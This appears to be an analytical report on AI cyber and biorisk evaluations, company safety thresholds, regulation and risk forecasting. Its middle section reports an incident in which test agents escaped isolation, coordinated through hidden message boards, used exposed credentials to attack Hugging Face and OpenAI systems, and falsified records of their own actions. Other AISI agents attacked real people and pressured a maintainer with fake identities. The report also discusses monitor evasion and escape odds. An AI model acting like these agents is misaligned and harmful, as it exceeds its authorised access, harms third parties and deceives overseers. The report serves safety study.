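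Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones on average.

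Small gains in reliability compound over 32 steps, as with the robot filling a container of brackets. If the steps were independent and the model could not retry, it would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. The rise from three successes to six could also be chance, because each version had only ten attempts, although the first completion of Cooling Tower suggests the newer version was better.

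These tests start the model with a foothold inside the network, as if somebody had already broken in, and give it a standard set of attack tools and an explicit instruction to attack. The model has to explore the network and steal passwords for itself, but there are no active defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. On a defended network, somebody may notice the model exploring, so gathering information carries a risk that these tests leave out. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that useful tests now probably need active defenders. They acknowledge that such tests would cost more and depend on how skilled the defenders were.

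A partial score also doesn't show why a model stopped. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It may also have missed a fact earlier. Evaluators could investigate by giving the model the result of the failed step and letting it continue, similar to the graded hints used in tests of single flaws.

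The most recent results suggest that models have become much better at combining steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* builds long scenarios from attack trees, which list what an attacker needs before taking each step. Irregular had previously found that models often did well on separate tasks but failed to put them in order or recover from mistakes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on these scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, which succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. On short network-attack tasks, the rate rose only from 94% to 100%, partly because there was little room for improvement.

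On Irregular's evasion tasks, however, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI's ranges have no defenders, and this may matter more as models improve, because the skills those ranges test have been improving faster than evasion.

### The July 2026 incident

On 7 July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The same day, OpenAI restarted a set of security evaluations that accidentally provided some evidence on whether a model could.

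OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, the test in which a model has to produce working attacks on known flaws. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

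Some ExploitGym tasks had no solution because the flaw involved couldn't give an attacker what the task required. Agents with these tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. A few noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied software, and began leaving messages there. Eventually, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

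The agents gained more information and access than the test assumed, and each led to more of the other. After getting onto the internet, they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. The credentials let them act on the platform, and what they read there gave them access to more of it. After one agent showed it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the message board rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things.

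Much of this activity stemmed from a mistaken belief about how the test was graded. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers required by ExploitGym. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader, and their scores did not improve as a result, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their lack of information about the grader gave them a reason to seek more access, so it did not limit the harm.

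Cooperation let the agents do more than tests of each one alone would suggest. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use. This resembles Spera's proof, where components that pass separate checks become dangerous when they combine what they have. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a single long-running agent probably could not have. They are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, because agents also got in one another's way and never found a general way to fool the grader.

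The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its machines.

Wijk and colleagues had nearly all the relevant messages, but the transcripts were far too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The team's count of messages is therefore probably more reliable than its account of why particular agents acted as they did.

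AISI's *Incident Report* describes a related case from the same month, in which no agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools for a simulated attack, but the connection also let them reach people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used it against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. According to OpenAI, the instructions had identified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits.

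### Why a lack of access is a weak safety argument

On a network, better reasoning can increase a model's access. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't reach anything it could damage is assuming that this won't happen. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

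The chance of an escape also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. A developer who tested 100 agents would see no escapes 99% of the time. With 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If agents can leave one another messages, one escape may be enough to let them all escape. If a better model raised each agent's chance to 1 in 1,000, at least one escape among 20,000 agents would be almost certain, but a test of 100 agents would still show none about 90% of the time.

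Barriers can also fail together. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from one another and the internet, but they got past both restrictions through the same internal service. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into a path that nobody sees when assessing each one separately. It also concludes that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

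Developers can instead make a claim about propensity, arguing that a model would not use the access it could gain. The evidence on this is mixed. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability, but OpenAI also found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of unwanted behaviour.

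However, AISI found that in simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model that respects a clearly stated boundary may behave differently when it finds an opening nobody has mentioned, so evaluators need to test both situations.

### What permissions, budgets and monitoring still do

Restrictions can still make access slower and harder to gain, and give people more chances to notice an attempt. OpenAI closed one route and rebuilt the shared service on 5 and 6 July, which wiped a message board that agents had created. New runs began late on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. The delay was short, but long enough for someone to intervene if they had been watching. When Hugging Face later revoked credentials, some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access, and one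 decided to wait for the service to recover. Most of the agents had already stopped by then, so it's hard to know whether a full group would have found another way in.

An agent's budget limits how long it can keep looking for information and access. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the incident. But limiting each agent doesn't necessarily limit the group. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others.

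Cost restrains outside attackers even less. In AISI's July tests, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model made less progress, but an attacker could afford many attempts with it.

Monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run this software on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI was assessing its own system after studying this incident. OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. In about 7% of the July transcripts, agents falsified the record of some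 of their own actions, though Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of this.

An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call advised against stopping it because they saw no need. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

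OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, assuming that any one of them may fail. If three controls each fail one time in ten, an attacker gets past all three one time in a thousand when the failures are independent, but one time in ten when a single weakness defeats them all. Checking the controls for shared weaknesses may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a fourth control.

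A developer can still use limited access as part of a safety argument by estimating how long a model would need to gain the access it lacks, and how quickly staff would notice and stop it. Both estimates need updating for each new model. In July, the agents went from their first messages to running commands on Hugging Face's servers in about three days. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days later.

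## What company frameworks, laws and risk methods separate

Connecting a model to the internet or to laboratory equipment can make it more dangerous without changing the model. The developer's safety framework, which sets the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, partly determines whether the developer then has to reassess the risk. New access may not trigger a reassessment if a threshold refers only to what the model can do. With a threshold that refers to harm in general, the company has to decide which skills, information and means of acting to assume.

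Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the existing thresholds when it classified GPT-6 Astra in September.

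The table takes one biological, one cyber and one autonomy threshold from each company. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Reasoning skill | Information access | Actuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Combined with information, as scarce expertise | Combined with skill | A well-resourced team supplies it |
| Anthropic: cyber | No threshold in this policy | No threshold in this policy | No threshold in this policy |
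| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Moderate capacity for goal-directed operation and subterfuge | Partly, through access to sensitive assets | Extensive access to sensitive assets |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Not separated from information | Only a baseline, the tools of 2021 | Not specified |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Finding new flaws or devising new strategies | In one version, people supply only a goal | No human help, but tools not specified |
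| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Comparable to a mid-career research engineer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | Not specified | Only a baseline without generative AI | Actors have low to medium resources |
| Google: cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Only a baseline without generative AI | Not specified |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Instrumental reasoning | Discovering details of its own deployment | Getting round basic oversight, but means not specified |

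A model's existing access is a condition for crossing only one of the thresholds, Anthropic's misalignment threshold. Most of the others describe a result, such as uplift or a successful attack, and leave evaluators to decide what the model and its user start with.

### Biological thresholds and who supplies the laboratory

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each based on a different kind of user. The threshold for weapons that already exist covers models that significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic does not specify what equipment this person has. Hong and colleagues gave novices a working laboratory and materials in their eight-week trial, so a success there would be strong evidence about the threshold only if an attacker could get something similar.

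For novel weapons, Anthropic describes the user more fully, giving the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because the team has money and staff from the start, actuation is largely held fixed, and the threshold concerns what the model's expertise adds.

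That expertise still combines reasoning skill with information, since a model could replace the specialist either by remembering relevant results or by working out new ones. It may also include tacit knowledge, which written tests don't measure.

OpenAI sets its High threshold at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. At the Critical level, a model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle itself once connected to tools and equipment. This mention of equipment is the clearest reference to physical actuation in the three frameworks. The Critical threshold covers what a model could do if connected, which Sharkey and colleagues would call an absolute capability, so leaving a model unconnected doesn't keep it below the threshold.

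Google defines its CBRN threshold as uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. In simplified form,

additional expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of actors who try, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and H is the harm that a success would cause. The result can change even if the model does not. Suppose a model raises an actor's chance of having a sound plan and the necessary facts from 10% to 30% (all of these numbers are invented). If 1% of actors with a plan and facts can carry it out, the model adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. If cheaper laboratory services raise that 1% to 5%, the same model adds a full percentage point, five times as much.

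Google measures uplift in what it calls reference scenarios, which could specify such assumptions. The threshold's wording does not specify them, so two evaluators using different scenarios could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

The three companies also use different baselines: the tools of 2021 for OpenAI, the models of 2023 for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, and a world without generative AI for Google. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that comparing each model with a moving baseline, such as competitors' latest models, can hide a steady rise in total risk. A fixed past baseline avoids this problem but is hard to reproduce in a trial, because a control group using today's web will come across AI-written answers. The measured uplift may therefore be smaller than the uplift over the 2021 or 2023 baseline.

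### Cyber thresholds and the right tools

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical cyber capability, either of which is sufficient. The first is that a model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal. The second condition includes some information gathering as well as skill, because the model would have to find out about the target for itself.

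In the same announcement, OpenAI says that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". The test results it published came from a version with special access for security work, not the default product. The classification therefore describes what Astra can do under favourable conditions. This is an appropriate basis for deciding how well to protect Astra's weights, since a thief could supply the tools and would not be bound by the product's restrictions. The classification is a much less direct estimate of what an ordinary customer can do with Astra.

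A model meets Google's cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This wording covers both a novice who gets a complete attack from a model and an expert who gets one missing piece, without distinguishing between them. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends that cyber threat models specify the tools, skills and resources that a successful attack needs. It also recommends distinguishing types of attacker, from novices to the organised groups behind long-running intrusions.

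Such attacker profiles matter because the user may already have any of the three factors. A model that can only explain a published flaw may help a novice with a laptop considerably, but hardly help an experienced group that already has a foothold in the victim's network. A model that can find a new flaw may help the group more, because its members already know how to use one. A single uplift score averaged over both attackers would hide this difference.

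The threshold table in Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber row, but the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California law, uses capability tiers to assess cyber offence along with CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. Anyone comparing companies only by their best-known policies would miss the cyber assessment.

### Autonomy thresholds and existing access

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or alter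 the evidence about their safety.

Under this definition, the same model could be above the threshold in one job and below it in another. A copy that edits training code and analyses safety tests has extensive access to sensitive assets, while one that answers customers' cooking questions has little. Anthropic's column heading, "Capability or usage threshold", allows for this variation. But the phrase "access to sensitive assets" covers both reading and writing. A model that can read the safety tests might learn how to pass them, while one that can edit the results could record a pass without learning how.

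Anthropic distinguishes more factors in its recommended safeguards for this threshold than in the threshold itself. Developers can restrict and compartmentalise models' access, show that models lack the ability to commit sabotage unnoticed, monitor their behaviour, or gather evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive. Anthropic expects that the first safety arguments may rely heavily on limited capability, as METR later did in its review of the company's July 2026 risk report. Such arguments weaken as models improve, so developers would then need to rely more on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about propensity.

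Google's nearest equivalent is the level for stealth and situational awareness, which applies when a model's reasoning abilities let it discover and use relevant details of its deployment and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level if, without further safeguards, Google could no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Unusually, this wording distinguishes reasoning from finding information. It treats finding information as an ability of the model, although the result also depends on what information the deployment exposes. In AISI's sandbox, for example, the OpenClaw agent could identify the institute only because some clues remained.

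Thresholds for automating AI research often measure the result instead. Google's first level applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice that rate, one year would bring two such years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

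If computing power still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27 times to reach 81. A model with excellent research ideas might not achieve this if it had too few processors to test them. The measure therefore depends on actuation and experimental feedback as well as reasoning skill. Anthropic also clarified in July that a model would not cross this part of the threshold if it greatly accelerated research while other factors slowed progress by the same amount. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it means staying below the threshold is weak evidence of limited skill.

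### Access in the safeguards

Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks attend less systematically to affordances than to capabilities. They also point out that capability thresholds serve as a proxy for risk and often leave out context, including who might attack. Safety-critical industries usually set criteria for the severity and probability of harm in a particular use. A framework that refers only to capability makes it harder to decide which safeguard would interrupt the harm and how strong it needs to be.

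Affordances do appear in the frameworks. Google considers them when it identifies risks and lists "limiting affordances" among its safeguards for misalignment and automated AI research. In its evaluations, it also tries to add the software and computing power that people will probably combine with a model. But if an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google treats the risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. The stated trigger for reassessing later versions is a meaningful increase in capability that could undermine the earlier safety case. Google does not name connecting an unchanged model to a new tool as a trigger, though it could count the resulting system as having new capabilities.

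Google makes better use of the distinction when it sets security levels. It expects systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than a model alone, to accelerate AI research, so someone who stole only the weights would have less capability than Google. Partly for this reason, it recommends a lower security level for the acceleration threshold than for full automation of research. This reasoning would apply much less to a model that could rebuild the missing workflow for the thief.

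OpenAI has paid more attention to access since the attack on Hugging Face. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced restrictions on network and tool access for its higher-capability models and paused activities involving Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". "Access" and "affect" correspond closely to information access and actuation. OpenAI also promised that its revised framework would better reflect the environments in which models operate.

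OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on both a model's capability and its access to tools. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so excluding models without tools saves a lot of computing power. But this carries some risk, because a model without tools can still influence the people who read its answers.

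A developer could write thresholds in the same way. It might let a model read a company's code after one set of tests, but require further tests before the model could change that code. This would tie each grant of access to evidence about the particular risk it creates, which a general label such as High or Critical does not do.

### The EU code and California's law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers of advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 1.3 of its safety and security chapter lists model capabilities, propensities and affordances separately. The ability to use tools or "to control physical systems" is a capability, while access to those tools or systems is an affordance. A model may therefore be good at operating a robot but have no access to one.

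The lists have no comparable pair of entries for information. Facts about weapons that a model learned in training would come under its CBRN capabilities, while a search engine would come under access to tools. A company can classify everything relevant under these lists and still not know which facts the model needs, or whether it already learned them in training. Removing a search tool and filtering the training data are different safeguards, so a company would have to distinguish learned facts from searchable ones itself.

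The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might follow the Code, lists "tool use" under both capabilities and affordances. In the Code's terms, the first entry should describe skill and the second access, but the identical labels blur that distinction and make it hard to tell what an assessor would record under each. The more practical November version calls for a lighter assessment before a developer grants a model new tools or gives new teams access to it, and a full assessment when the model's affordances change materially.

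The Code's elicitation rule requires evaluators to try to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by adjusting its computing budget, supporting software and tools. Their efforts must at least match what a relevant attacker could realistically do, and their tests must at least match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, including equivalent access to tools. If customers will have web search, a test without it would not be enough.

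The Code does not require a second test without the tools, but a company that relies on disconnecting its model as a safeguard would need that result too.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, leaves most of these choices to companies. As Anthropic explains, it requires frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines those risks partly by what a model does, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The first mainly involves skill and information, while the second also requires the model to act.

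SB 53 explicitly excludes risks from information in a model's output if that information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This prevents a company from being held responsible when its model repeats an encyclopedia. However, a novice may gain a lot from a model that selects the right public documents, explains them and corrects misunderstandings. The computer-based trials of novices, in which everyone could search the web, suggest that such help can be valuable even when the facts are public. Whether the exclusion covers this help could depend on how broadly a court reads "substantially similar form".

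### Methods that divide risk more finely

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. In a nuclear plant, engineers identify sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. In the AI version, assessors first look for hazards under several headings, including a system's capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances, and the areas of society it could affect. They then trace how a hazard could lead to harm, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. The estimates use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little historical data for precise figures.

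Listing domain knowledge separately from capabilities gets closer to separating information from reasoning skill than the company thresholds do. Suppose a model plans experiments well but lacks facts about a particular virus. An assessor could record the good planning under capabilities and the missing facts under domain knowledge, then check whether the model could look them up. If a later model learned those facts, the assessor could change only the domain knowledge entry and trace the effect through the rest of the path.

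Live access to information still falls under affordances, alongside actuation. The method also can't ensure that assessors think of every path. Wisakanto and colleagues emphasise that AI systems can fail in new ways, which makes them harder to analyse than a reactor with known components.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) concentrates on conditions outside the model, which it divides into deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is where and for what purpose an organisation uses the system, and permissions are what the organisation authorises it to do with its affordances. An AI assistant in a hospital might have a connection to the medical records system, which is an affordance, but permission only to read appointments. The same permission would matter less in a sports club's scheduling system.

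Organisations that separate permissions from affordances can change the permissions immediately, without first measuring a model's capabilities and propensities, which is harder. They can remove write permission today and restore it after further tests. Permissions can also distinguish reading from writing, which a general entry such as "database access" does not. But a permission reliably limits a model only if software enforces it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without having permission to do so.

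### Using one number for everything

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

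perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that always spread its guesses evenly over ten possible tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity reflects both stored information and whatever reasoning helps a model predict the next token. Suppose a text has two difficult tokens, a chemical's boiling point and the result of a new calculation. One model gives the correct boiling point a probability of 0.9 and the correct result 0.1. A second model reverses these probabilities. Both have a perplexity of 1/√(0.9 × 0.1), or about 3.3, on these tokens, although the first is better at recalling facts and the second at reasoning.

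Actuation doesn't enter the formula. A model has the same perplexity on a given text whether it runs on an isolated computer or has a bank account and a fleet of robots. Further training could also make a model much better at using tools without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict a model's danger only to the extent that the other factors affecting danger change with perplexity.

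Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised related objections a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. But he also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. A shared number could still help outsiders notice sudden progress if companies measure it on the same text and nobody treats slow progress as proof of safety.

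### The case for simple thresholds

A simple threshold is easier to measure and enforce than a full description of a model's skill, information and access. In METR's example framework, a model reaches a cyber threshold when it can solve, with 50% reliability, security challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Companies could dispute the choice of challenges, but they would have a test to run. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. It has revised its automated research threshold twice since February and describes it as difficult to put into practice.

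Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is simpler still because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ may pose systemic risk. Anthropic also favoured a compute threshold in a June 2026 policy proposal, though it thought a capability threshold might make sense later. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies need to do a closer assessment, but it can't replace that assessment because more training tends to raise both stored knowledge and reasoning skill, and it doesn't determine which tools the model will have.

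Access can also change after release, which is a stronger argument for setting thresholds by capability alone. A customer may connect a model to tools that its developer never considered. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add search, remove its refusals and run it with any software. If a company classified such a model as safe because it had no web access at release, the classification could be wrong within a day. The company should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it could do with any tools an attacker could realistically obtain, and use a similar standard when deciding how well to protect secret weights from theft.

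This argument is much weaker for models that a company keeps under its own control, because the company decides which internal systems its model can read or change and can withdraw that access later. Access is also easier to measure than capability in some respects, since administrators can list permissions and check logs, but nobody can test every prompt that might reveal an ability. Administrators would still need to test for access routes missing from the list.

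A framework could use a capability threshold alone for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights, and add conditions about access for decisions a company can reverse. For example, crossing a threshold could always require strong protection of the weights, while permissions to run commands, spend money and operate equipment would each need separate evidence. The company would also have to review each permission for every new model.

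## How test scores are turned into risk estimates

Crossing a threshold obliges a company to act, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is. To decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile, or whether a risk is low enough to accept, somebody has to estimate the probability of harm from test scores. That requires judging how closely the test resembles the real task, who might attempt the task, what they already have, and what would still stop them.

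Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform, then choose a threat model and a specific scenario, and only then pick the abilities to test. In their example, an official worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might attack it from inside. These attackers already know the site, so they would gain little from a model's skill at researching targets from outside, but a lot from its ability to move between machines without setting off security software. The research score would matter more if the attacker were a stranger to the site.

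### From a laboratory trial to the chance of an outbreak

The eight-week laboratory trial with novices gives an unusually clear view of how test results are linked to risk estimates, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast both the trial's results and real-world harm. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks, and estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

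The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to succeed. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so the sizes of the gaps between them are uncertain, but the ranking held in more than three-quarters of the resamples Parry and colleagues drew from the answers. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

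Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Novices with models had succeeded about a fifth as often as the median forecaster had expected. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift. It was 1.3% if half of participants succeeded and 0.3% if 5% did.

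### Why the risk moves less than the skill

Those three hypothetical answers lie close to a straight line:

risk (in %) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × s

where s is the percentage of novices with models who succeed. The line gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Parry and colleagues did not fit it, and three medians are thin material, but it suggests a simple explanation. About 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices at all. They would cover laboratory accidents, which the survey's definition includes, along with states and trained scientists. Only the other 0.1 points come from novices with models. Multiplying novices' success by five turns 0.1 into 0.5 and leaves the 0.2 alone, which makes 0.7%.

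The remaining obstacles to an attack can't by themselves explain a small change in forecasts. A novice who masters the laboratory tasks would still need to get materials, combine the tasks into one project and release the product. Under the multiplication rule, those steps keep the probability of an attack small, but a fivefold rise in one factor still raises that probability fivefold. The steps dampen the change only if one of them is the weakest link, which limits the chance of success even as laboratory skill improves. Forecasters should also change their estimates little if they think that volunteers in a stocked laboratory tell us little about real attackers, whatever the volunteers achieve.

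The survey provides some evidence for this reading. Parry and colleagues found that the trial's results lowered forecasts of an outbreak much less than forecasts that novices could complete a whole virus-making protocol, a task closer to the skill the trial measured.

The forecasts are not entirely consistent, though. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. When forecasters were asked to suppose a success rate of 25%, the median risk was 0.7%. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since a strong result with 2026 models might imply still stronger models by 2028. But asking people for a new estimate after changing one assumption also encourages them to change their answer. The median risk moved by 0.1 points when forecasters saw real evidence that their expected success rate was off by 22 points, but by 0.4 points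 when they were asked to imagine a 20-point rise.

### What a benchmark result was worth

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, connected risk to written tests as well as to practical ability. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI reached some level of capability by early 2026.

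The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. The test is a written test of troubleshooting, and novices using models later outscored experts on it.

Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%. The institute began work on the later survey in August 2025, and the median estimate of its 77 forecasters was 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two panels contained different people and answered slightly different questions, but the test result doesn't seem to have convinced the later panel that the danger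 had grown fivefold.

In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, slightly less than if AI did well on the written test. This is strange, because so many people being able to make a virus is surely closer to a catastrophe than a high score on a test that is supposed to predict that ability. The experts may have treated a high score as a sign of rapid progress on everything else, including design skills that novices wouldn't need to make influenza. The order of the medians could also be due to chance.

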